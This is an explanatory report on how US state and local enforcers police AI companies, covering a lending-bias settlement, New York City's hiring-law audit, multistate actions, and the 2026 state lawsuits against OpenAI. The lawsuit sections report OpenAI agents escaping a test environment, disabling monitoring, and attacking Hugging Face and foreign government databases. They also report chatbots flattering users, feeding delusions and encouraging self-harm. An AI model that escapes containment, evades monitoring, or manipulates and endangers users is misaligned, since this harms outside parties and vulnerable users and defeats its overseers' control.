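Massachusetts published a much fuller account of what its investigators found at Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used AI models to help decide who could borrow and at what interest rate. The state announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025, in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The agreement itself, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains several allegations:

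- Until September 2017, the model for refinancing loans scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones.
- Until June 2023, the company automatically rejected applicants who didn't have at least a green card.
- Some rejected applicants received wrong or vague reasons, because employees had to pick from a menu that left out reasons the models actually used.
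- The company never tested its models for disparate impact.

Investigators could establish most of this by reading Earnest's records. They could check whether the menu listed a reason. In internal chats, underwriters expressed uncertainty and discussed individual underwriters' biases. Earnest's policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received any. Only the claim about college default rates clearly required statistics, and the agreement doesn't give the size of the gap or the state's method for measuring it. Earnest denied all the allegations.

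The failure to test is the most useful allegation for other offices. Massachusetts alleged that deploying the models without reasonable precautions against discrimination was itself unfair or deceptive. On that theory, an office can ask for the company's tests and, if there are none, doesn't have to find the best bias test and run it. But a company could defeat the theory by running a cheap, weak test, and the office would then have to argue about testing methods.

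Earnest has to stop using college default rates and school rankings in its models, and test the models every year and after events such as a model update. It must keep an inventory of each lending model's training data, parameters and test results, and use models whose decisions people can interpret. It also has to send the attorney general a report on its first compliance review and then annual reports for three years. If the attorney general asks, it must provide raw data on Massachusetts customers.

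None of these terms sets the largest acceptable gap between groups. Earnest's employees will choose the tests, at least at first, and somebody in the attorney general's office has to be able to tell whether they chose well.

### The audit of New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when an enforcement office lacks technical skill or doesn't use it. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. It sets no passing score, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds a large gap between groups. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

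In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The issues included audit quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

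The companies had published the summaries, so lack of access doesn't explain why the department missed these problems. The state auditors faulted the department for not using its own enforcement workbook and not consulting the city's technology office, which had relevant expertise.

The 17 findings are only potential violations. The department declined to investigate all of them fully, so nobody knows how many would have held up against a company's defense. Researchers found the 32 companies through their published audits, so the sample left out companies that used a covered tool but published nothing, which may be the larger problem. An employer can also decide that the law doesn't apply because its tool doesn't "substantially assist" hiring decisions. To challenge that, an investigator has to learn how much weight the employer's staff give the tool's score, which is usually impossible from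 outside the company.

Complaints were unlikely to alert the department to violations. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75 percent of the calls. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to consult the technology office. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

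The department is a city agency, not a prosecutor's office, and lawyers preparing for a trial would probably have read the audits more closely. But the audit is the best direct evidence available on how well a local office judges technical compliance, and it isn't encouraging. It also partly supports shared enforcement, since a second government office found far more in the same evidence.

### No frontier safety case yet

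As of early December 2026, no state appears to have enforced a frontier-model safety statute. New York's RAISE Act isn't in effect yet, and there has been no public penalty case under California's SB 53.

California sued OpenAI over its safety practices on November 16, 2026. In July, about 700 of the company's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. It does not mention a request for SB 53 penalties.

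The definitions in SB 53 may be one reason. A developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Proving such an increase would require expert testimony about harms that never occurred. The UCL has no such threshold, but its maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation and applied the maximum to both defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted one violation for each customer misled by OpenAI's safety claims.

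The complaint includes one allegation that a layperson can check. According to the state, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI could answer that the two figures use different definitions. The attorney general served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued less than seven weeks later.

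The claim that OpenAI tested models without adequate safeguards is harder to prove, because it requires establishing what a careful laboratory would have done. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That might show that no accepted standard existed, or that OpenAI knew about the danger. The state also cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). These reports give the office technical evidence without a laboratory of its own, but citing them in a lawsuit may make other developers more reluctant to publish such findings.

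### Staff and technologists

Few offices can yet do much technical work themselves. Some have only a few people to handle all consumer protection. An outside expert charging $500 an hour for 200 hours would cost more than twice what Colorado's legislature budgeted for the first year of its new AI law.

Some of the larger offices are hiring. In late 2025 California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease and colleagues. An office needs people who can capture a chatbot's behavior or search a company's logs, as well as someone who understands how models work. Texas has a dedicated privacy unit, which Troutman Pepper (2024) connects to the Pieces case. An Illinois official said at a March 2026 conference that states had hired former staff of the FTC and the US Department of Justice for antitrust work, DLA Piper reports.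 The same month, Washington State let its attorney general use civil investigative demands in more kinds of cases, including discrimination. Technical staff need such powers to obtain a model's test results, which are useful only if someone can interpret them.

Much less is publicly known about technologists in local offices. A small county like Trinity is unlikely to employ a machine learning engineer, but it could still prove that an image has no label, or borrow an expert from the attorney general. Los Angeles or San Francisco could hire their own expert and spread the cost over several cases.

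Outside experts have drawbacks besides cost. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, or may want to. An office also usually brings in an expert after it has chosen its legal theory and written its demands for records, and the expert may find that it asked for the wrong ones. A staff technologist can help from the start and later review the company's annual reports.

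### Private lawyers who take a share

An office that can't afford a large case can hire contingency-fee counsel. The firm pays its lawyers and often the experts, and if the case fails, taxpayers usually owe it nothing. This may be the only way for a small office to take a case against a large AI company through trial. California cities and counties used such lawyers against lead paint makers in a lawsuit that began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019.

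Critics object that a lawyer paid a share of the recovery has a reason to pursue whatever pays, when a prosecutor should decide whether a case is just. The fee comes out of money that would otherwise go to the public. For technical violations, the incentive also distorts the choice of remedy. At a 25 percent fee, private counsel would have earned $625,000 from the Earnest settlement and nothing from the Pieces settlement, which required only disclosures. Such a firm would probably have refused the Pieces case or pressed for money instead of some of the disclosures.

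The California Supreme Court first addressed the problem in *People ex rel. Clancy v. Superior Court* (1985). The city of Corona had hired a private lawyer to act against an adult bookstore, agreeing to pay $60 an hour if the city won and $30 if it lost. The court disqualified the lawyer, who had a financial stake in winning, because someone who uses the government's power in such a case must be neutral.

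The court relaxed that rule in the lead paint case, *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), allowing contingency fees as long as the government's own lawyers kept control. The contract must let the government lawyers veto the private lawyers' decisions and must reserve settlement decisions for the government lawyers, and the companies must be free to contact them directly. The court distinguished the bookstore case partly because the paint companies weren't at risk of having an ongoing business shut down. In *American Bankers Management Company v. Heryford* (2018), a federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to Trinity County's use of contingency-fee counsel in a UCL case for civil penalties.

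A UCL suit for penalties over an AI company's past advertising would probably satisfy these rulings if the contract gave the public lawyers control. A suit to shut down a chatbot would be closer to the bookstore case, and the company would have a better argument for removing the private lawyers.

An office's formal control over a private firm may also have little effect in a technical case. Suppose the firm's expert concludes that a hiring model is biased, and the company offers to change it but refuses to pay. A deputy district attorney has the power to accept the offer over the firm's objection, but has to know whether the change would fix the model. The office therefore needs a technical adviser who doesn't share in the fee.

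## How do states act together, and what do the OpenAI lawsuits show?

An attorney general who lacks the staff for a large case can share it with other states. In a typical multistate action, lawyers from a few offices investigate a company and negotiate with it on behalf of dozens. In the OpenAI lawsuits, by contrast, eight attorneys general filed separate but partly identical complaints on October 14, 2026, and at least four others have sued on their own. No single court or negotiating team is in charge of all the cases.

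### How a multistate action works

No statute sets out how a multistate action works, so the offices run it by agreement and custom. Suppose consumer protection lawyers in Ohio suspect that a chatbot company sells children's conversations to advertisers. They ask their counterparts in other states whether they have complaints about the company too, and 30 offices say they are interested. Joining at this stage commits an office to very little.

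When thirty offices investigate a company together, they can't all question the same engineer, so perhaps eight of them form an executive committee, led by one or two of the eight. The committee's lawyers draft the document demands, interview witnesses, hire experts and talk to the company. The other offices get updates and can comment on major decisions. This lets a state with only two consumer protection lawyers take part in a case against a global company.

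The group has no legal powers of its own, so each civil investigative demand comes from a particular state and relies on that state's law. To share what they learn, the offices sign a common interest agreement, promising to keep one another's legal analysis confidential. Without one, an office that sent its analysis to another state might lose the right to withhold it from the company in court. The company usually wants a confidentiality agreement too before it lets one state share company documents with the others. Public records laws differ, so some offices can promise more secrecy than others. The company may also sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the states' deadline for suing while the two sides talk.

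If the talks succeed, the committee and the company agree on one set of terms, which the committee sends to the other offices. Each attorney general decides whether to sign, and states that didn't help investigate can often still join. The company wants as many signatures as possible, because any state that stays out can still sue, and it may reserve the right to cancel the deal if too few join. Each participating state then files its own complaint and consent judgment in its own court, usually on the same day and in nearly the same words. If the company later breaks the terms, each state can enforce its own judgment.

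The states decide among themselves how to divide settlement money. Larger states generally get more, and so do the states that did the work. In the 2022 settlement over Google's location tracking, 40 states shared $391.5 million. Oregon, which led the negotiations together with Nebraska, received about $14.8 million, or nearly 4 percent of the total, though it has a little under 2 percent of the 40 states' residents.

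A state can leave until it signs, and some states collect more money alone. Arizona, which sued Google separately, collected $85 million, or about $12 per resident, compared with Oregon's $3.50. Texas also stayed out and in 2025 settled its location claims together with other privacy claims for $1.375 billion. But Arizona apparently got none of the changes to Google's practices that the 40 states won. A state that sues alone also has to build the case with its own staff or pay outside lawyers.

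### The standing bodies

Many of these groups form through the National Association of Attorneys General, which dates from 1907. The association holds conferences, trains staff, keeps a database of multistate settlements and helps attorneys general circulate joint letters. It can't investigate or sue anyone.

The Consortium of Privacy Regulators is smaller and more specialized. CalPrivacy and the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon announced it in April 2025, and Minnesota and New Hampshire joined that October. The members enforce similar privacy laws, meet regularly and share expertise. In September 2025, CalPrivacy and three of the attorneys general jointly contacted businesses that seemed to be ignoring the browser signal for opting out of data sales. The consortium is better suited to discussing how AI companies use customers'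 data than what chatbots tell teenagers.

In November 2025, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah announced an AI task force with the Attorney General Alliance, an association of state law officers. OpenAI and Microsoft took part from the start. The task force is supposed to identify new risks and develop basic safeguards for AI developers to follow. It has no power to enforce those safeguards, and companies that take part get no immunity. Within a year, a dozen states were suing OpenAI, though North Carolina and Utah were not among them.

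### From warning letters to the first suits

The attorneys general first approached the chatbot companies by letter. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by lawyers at the firm O'Melveny, lists the main letters. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general accused leading AI companies' chatbots of having sexualized conversations with minors and encouraging violence and drug use. That December, 42 attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning replies that flatter users or feed false beliefs, and warned that companies might face civil and even criminal liability. They also asked for independent audits, which two states later asked judges to impose. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general pressed xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexual images of people without their consent.

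A letter like this has no legal force, but a prosecutor can later use it to show that a company knew about a danger and carried on. In many states, a knowing violation brings a higher penalty. Signing a letter takes little effort, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many offices are prepared to sue.

Some offices also dealt with OpenAI directly. California's Rob Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings met with the company in 2025 following reports that a young Californian had died by suicide after using a chatbot, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) and related press releases. Bonta had unusual leverage because he was reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure. He cleared it in return for a binding agreement requiring an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according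 to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item based on Politico reporting.

Kentucky filed the first state suit over an AI chatbot in January 2026, against Character Technologies. The company's service, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters and has more than 20 million monthly users. Kentucky alleges that the company designed the characters to create emotional attachment, told parents and minors that the service was safe, and used age checks and filters that children could easily get around. The complaint describes the suicides of two users, aged 13 and 14. Kentucky wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and disgorgement, which means giving up profits from illegal conduct.

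Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. An injunction could stop the company from reversing that decision, but much of the dispute is about what it did earlier. The O'Melveny lawyers called the complaint a template that other states could adapt to their own laws, and pointed out that the private law firm representing Kentucky had played a leading role in the litigation over opioids and social media.

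Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, names five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Attorney General James Uthmeier had opened a criminal investigation in April over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The civil suit's ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and strict liability, which makes the seller of a defective product responsible even if it was careful.

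Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a coalition of states was investigating OpenAI and had asked for information on many topics. This looks like the start of an ordinary multistate action, but it didn't stop individual states from pursuing their own suits.

After the Hugging Face incident in July, the states had questions about how OpenAI controlled its experimental models, in addition to ChatGPT's effects on users. Fifteen states, including Iowa and Pennsylvania, demanded an explanation in early August, according to 1430 KASI's *Iowa, 14 Other States Asking for Transparency, Accountability, From Open AI* (2026) and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Iowa sued ten weeks later, but Pennsylvania isn't among the twelve states that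 have sued.

### Twelve suits against OpenAI

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed the eight suits of October 14. Texas sued on October 23 and California on November 16. Oregon followed with a suit over child safety, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* on November 17. The table compares the first eleven suits.

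| State and date | Court | Laws invoked | Conduct alleged | Relief sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 1 | Highlands County circuit court | UDAP law, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | Marketing ChatGPT as safe, including to children, while hiding serious risks | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, disgorgement, an end to false safety claims, limits on collecting minors' data |
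| Eight states, October 14 | A state court in each state | UDAP laws; some privacy and child safety laws | Unfounded safety claims, harm to children and adults, collecting children's data, agents that broke into other companies' systems | Financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards |
| Texas, October 23 | Collin County district court | UDAP law and a law on children's online safety | False claims of safety and reliability, no effective age checks, no proper tools for parents | Up to $10,000 per UDAP violation, disgorgement, a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors, outside approval of new models |
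| California, November 16 | San Francisco Superior Court | UCL and public nuisance law | Testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it | Civil penalties, disgorgement, an injunction, abatement of the nuisance |

On September 28, Florida also requested a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case is pending. Its two main terms would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

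*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the courts for the October 14 suits. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) gives the statutes for four of the states.

| State | Court | Laws invoked |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Maricopa County Superior Court | Consumer protection law |
| Arkansas | Faulkner County Circuit Court | Consumer protection law |
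| Idaho | Ada County District Court | Consumer protection law |
| Iowa | Polk County District Court | Consumer Fraud Act |
| Kansas | Shawnee County District Court | Consumer Protection Act |
| Montana | Lewis and Clark County District Court | Consumer protection and privacy laws |
| Nebraska | Buffalo County District Court | Consumer Protection Act, Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act, Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act |
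| West Virginia | Mason County Circuit Court | Consumer protection laws |

The same outside lawyers represent all eight states, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. As evidence, they cite dangerous medical advice, conversations that encouraged suicide or violence, and replies that fed users' delusions. They also accuse the company of creating a false impression of safety in less obvious ways, such as pledging a share of its computing power to safety research and not delivering it, and rating its app as suitable for 12- or 13-year-olds. Finally, they allege that OpenAI used ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent on it, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

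The laws in both tables are general consumer, privacy, child safety or nuisance laws. Texas used its UDAP law instead of its AI statute. The AI statute would have given OpenAI 60 days to fix the problem, and several of its provisions require proof of intent.

### Where the states differ

Most of the October complaints seem to use the runaway agents as further evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false. Iowa also brings a separate count over how the company tested autonomous agents. The difference could matter if OpenAI stopped advertising its products as safe. That would largely answer a deception claim about its future conduct, but the company could still be testing its agents carelessly.

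California's whole case is about such testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, promised the public that it tested them under strict control, and, in the weeks before the July attack, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. No advertisement deceived Hugging Face into buying anything, so an ordinary consumer claim describes its injury poorly. Public nuisance law fits better because it also protects people who have never used ChatGPT. A judge who finds a nuisance can order OpenAI to abate it, which would probably mean changing how the company contains and monitors its models.

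Florida also alleges a public nuisance, but it wants the court to find that marketing and distributing ChatGPT in Florida is itself a nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. California objects to what happens inside the company before it releases a model. A court could accept either theory and reject the other.

Florida and Texas ask for the most intrusive orders. Texas wants to bar OpenAI from releasing a new model to Texans until a court-approved outside evaluator has reviewed and approved it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI could comply by withholding the model from Texas and selling it everywhere else. The temporary injunction Florida seeks would restrict the development of new models, most of which presumably takes place outside Florida. A company can't build a model for only 49 states, so an order from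 a judge in Highlands County could delay a new model for everyone.

Florida and Texas are also suing Altman personally, while California names only the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. California's complaint lists only lawyers from the attorney general's office. Texas uses outside counsel, as Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*. No district attorney joined California's suit, although four had worked with the state's attorney general on the General Motors case that ended in May.

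### OpenAI's replies

When the multistate investigation became public in June, a spokesperson said OpenAI was cooperating and took the attorneys general's concerns seriously. The company responded to Florida by pointing to its parental controls and a tool that estimates users' ages.

OpenAI gave a similar answer to the October suits, saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The timing may help OpenAI. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that all of the allegations may predate August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections on suicide and sexual content. OpenAI can still owe penalties for what it did before then, but a judge deciding on an injunction will mainly want to know whether the problem continues. The states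 answered that it is far from clear the new version is safer, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

OpenAI said in October that it was reviewing its models' behavior and had found nothing close to the July incident involving runaway agents. In November, California alleged that OpenAI or outsiders had since identified similar attacks, including one on government databases abroad that held health information. The company and the state may be using different standards for "close", and the dispute will be hard to resolve until somebody outside OpenAI sees the full list of incidents.

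That list is in dispute. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Boone reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, published detailed technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. A judge can test the two accounts fairly easily by comparing the subpoenas with what the company handed over.

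Pusateri's main objection is that California appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge every major lab has identified. That is a weak legal defense, because an enforcer can generally choose which violator to sue first, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It is a better argument about the remedy, because an order against OpenAI wouldn't bind other labs that run similar tests, and it could put OpenAI at a disadvantage without making the other labs' tests safer. The FTC, by contrast, sent civil investigative demands about safety incidents to both OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny.

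### How closely the states coordinated

The eight October states used the same lawyers, filing date and core allegations, and four of the attorneys general announced their suits together at a press conference. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer whose firm represents people harmed by social media, called the suits the most significant coordinated state action yet against an AI company. But states in a multistate action normally file matching complaints on the day they settle, when little remains to argue about. These eight filed theirs at the start, so eight judges may have to rule on the same motions.

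They could have tried to avoid this by suing together in federal court, as 33 attorneys general did in a single complaint against Meta in 2023. Florida's experience may have influenced their decision not to. After Florida sued in its own courts, the defendants moved the case to federal court, and a federal judge sent it back in September, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Federal courts can bring similar cases from around the country before one judge for the early stages, but state courts can't do this across state lines. Many of the private suits against OpenAI in California's courts are already before a single judge there, but nobody can add Nebraska's case to them.

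Suing separately also let each attorney general choose a county. Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas and Montana sued in the county that contains the state capital. Arkansas, Florida, Nebraska, Texas and West Virginia sued in other counties. Plaintiffs sometimes choose a county for its judges or jurors, though a state may have more routine reasons.

Separate suits also give the states a tactical advantage. If each of eight courts had a 30 percent chance of accepting the shared theory, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept it is 94 percent. The true figure is lower because the judges will read many of the same passages and later judges can follow earlier ones. In many states, a company that loses on a factual question in one court may be unable to contest it again in another, but a win for OpenAI on that question wouldn't bind states that weren't part of the case.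 OpenAI could argue that eight states with the same lawyers should count as one side, but a court would probably be reluctant to treat Kansas as Iowa's representative.

Shared counsel does much of what an executive committee would normally do. The lawyers can use one draft, one set of experts and one collection of evidence for all eight states. This costs the states little, but it leaves much of the expertise with a private firm instead of the public staff who will handle the next case. A mistake in the shared passages will appear in every complaint that contains them.

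The other four states are less clearly part of any plan. Texas asked for outside review of new models and a ban on minors less than four weeks after Florida did. The two offices may have talked, or Texas may just have read Florida's public filing. The O'Melveny lawyers had predicted in May that states would copy Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI, and copying requires no agreement. Several of Texas's examples also come from private lawsuits, including one by the parents of a teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him it was safe to combine two drugs.

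Most of the states relied on overlapping public material, including private complaints, whistleblowers' accounts and OpenAI's own admissions, so the twelve suits don't represent twelve separate discoveries. California's investigators added new evidence by getting the company to admit how often it had lost control of its agents. That number is now in a public complaint, so the other states can use it without a confidentiality agreement.

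The states' alliances also change with the subject. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general, including Bonta, wrote to Congress to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Only five of the twelve states now suing OpenAI signed the letter: Arizona, California, Idaho, Kansas and Oregon. A company therefore can't predict from the signatures on such a letter which states will sue it.

States could still coordinate more if OpenAI decides to settle, because one deal with many states would be worth far more to the company than a deal with Iowa alone. Meta's settlement in August 2026 resolved claims by nearly every state. A similar deal with OpenAI would have to satisfy Florida and Texas, which want minors off ChatGPT, and California, which wants changes to how the company tests its models. If OpenAI offered only better protections for teenagers, California could refuse to sign and take its own case to trial.

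## Do many enforcers produce conflicting standards?

Florida, Texas and California are seeking different court orders against OpenAI, but the company could probably obey all of them. The states' settlements with Meta, and with landlords that used RealPage's rent-setting software, also differ from one enforcer to another, but none of the known terms requires something that another forbids. Companies have a stronger complaint about how much they could owe, because several offices can each count one software change as thousands of violations.

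### Four kinds of inconsistency

Sometimes a company cannot meet all of its duties at once. For example, one court might order a chatbot company to delete a user's conversations within 30 days, while another orders it to keep them for two years so that an auditor can read them. No public enforcers seem to have put an AI company in this position. The nearest case came from private litigation. In 2025 a federal magistrate judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including some that users had asked it to delete, and OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy promises. Lawyers can usually prevent such conflicts by writing an exception. General Motors' California judgment, for example, lets the company keep driving data that it needs for litigation.

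More often the duties differ, and a company can meet them all by following the strictest. For example, California generally gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027. A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states within 72 hours, but the report will be more rushed, and New York's deadline will in effect apply in California too.

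A third problem arises when two offices read one vague rule differently. Suppose two California offices examine hiring models under the state's ban on "unfair" practices. One office asks whether women's selection rate is at least 80 percent of men's. The other asks whether chance could explain the gap. A model recommends 400 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women. The women's rate is 85 percent of the men's, so the first office is satisfied. But a gap that wide would occur by chance less than one time in 100 if the model treated both groups alike, so the second office sues. Neither test is always stricter. If the model recommended 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the first office would object and the second wouldn't. A careful vendor could pass both tests, but it may not learn about the second until it is sued.

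Finally, several offices may seek penalties for the same act. This is happening to OpenAI, since several of the twelve states suing it object to the same public statements about safety, though no court has yet ordered it to pay. These states are all applying the same standard, which is that companies must not mislead people. A large total penalty therefore doesn't show that companies face conflicting standards, though critics sometimes cite it as proof.

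### How a settlement becomes a rule

When a legislature bans "unfair" practices, it leaves the details to later decisions. Judges would normally supply them case by case, but nearly all consumer cases end in settlements or defaults.

Most of the detailed instructions therefore come from consent judgments, which the two sides negotiate. Formally, these judgments bind only the companies that accept them. *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, 2026), which settled nine states' claims against the landlord LivCor, bars anyone from using it in another proceeding except to enforce it.

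Other companies study the terms anyway, because the same office might sue them next. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that this was why the FTC's privacy settlements had come to work much like judge-made law. Lawyers also studied the US Justice Department's November 2025 settlement with RealPage, but two law firms drew quite different lessons from it. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* asks in its subtitle whether the deal is a "blueprint" for safer algorithmic pricing. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* advises landlords that they can carry on "mostly with business as usual".

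Rules set by settlement can be oddly specific. The federal settlement lets RealPage train its models on landlords' private lease data only when the data is at least 12 months old, and bars it from modeling areas smaller than a state, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). No antitrust statute mentions 12 months; RealPage and the Justice Department agreed on that figure. Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, about a different case, that a voluntary settlement gives neither side everything it wanted. Federal law did require a public comment period before a judge could approve the RealPage deal, but state consent judgments usually don't include one. The judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026).

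Sometimes a defendant promotes the terms of its own settlement. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) calls the settlement a "new industry standard" and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Meta's stated reason is that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. This is probably true, and it also explains why Meta would not want to be the only company with limits.

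### Fair notice

Under a basic rule of American due process, people must be able to find out what the law forbids before the government punishes them. Companies argue that broad bans fail this requirement when an enforcer applies them to technical choices. The objection is stronger when there are many enforcers, because a company might follow one office's guidance and still face a suit from another.

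After hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times, the FTC called its security unfair. Wyndham argued that it had lacked fair notice of what the law required, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015. The court reasoned that Wyndham was entitled to notice that the statute could cover its conduct, not to advance notice of each security measure the FTC wanted. The unfairness test compares the likely harm with the cost of preventing it, and a company that has already suffered one break-in can make that comparison. But the court agreed with Wyndham that earlier FTC consent orders did little to clarify what the law required, since the companies in those cases had admitted nothing. This seriously weakens the case for treating settlements as guidance.

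The objection works better against vague orders than against vague laws. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" security program, because no judge could tell what would violate the order. Enforcers can respond by writing more precise orders, or by getting the company to accept some vagueness in advance. LivCor, for example, agreed that a court may hold it in contempt for breaking a term that is reasonably detailed, "whether or not it is clear and unambiguous on its face".

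Defenders of general standards reply, as Congress did in 1914, that any list of forbidden practices leaves loopholes. When most states copied the FTC's ban around 1970, nobody sold a chatbot that might claim to be a licensed psychiatrist. Under a closed list, that claim would have stayed legal in each state until its legislature banned it. This reply seems right for deception, because a company knows, or can find out, whether its own statement is true. It is much less convincing for the hiring vendor, which wanted to comply and couldn't have known which bias test the second office would choose. An injunction would correct the model without punishing the vendor for a wrong guess, so the fair-notice objection applies mostly to penalties in the first case of its kind.

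### One text for almost every state

The Meta case ended with unusually uniform terms. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories accepted a single agreement worth up to $17.1 billion, and that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. The states had accused Meta of using features that encouraged children and teenagers to spend too much time on Instagram and Facebook, which Meta denied.

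A federal judge in Oakland entered the judgment on August 26, 2026, the day the parties filed it. PPC Land (2026) lists the main product changes, which Meta has six months to make. Teenagers lose access overnight and after two hours of use a day, and the apps hide "like" counts by default. Only a parent can turn off the two-hour limit, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Meta will also mute notifications during school hours.

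These 51 attorneys general enforce differently worded consumer laws, but Meta runs Instagram as one service, and both sides benefited from a single set of features. The terms are also easy to check, since an investigator can open a test account for a 15-year-old and time how long it works. Checking whether Meta correctly identifies its teenage users would be harder and would probably require internal records.

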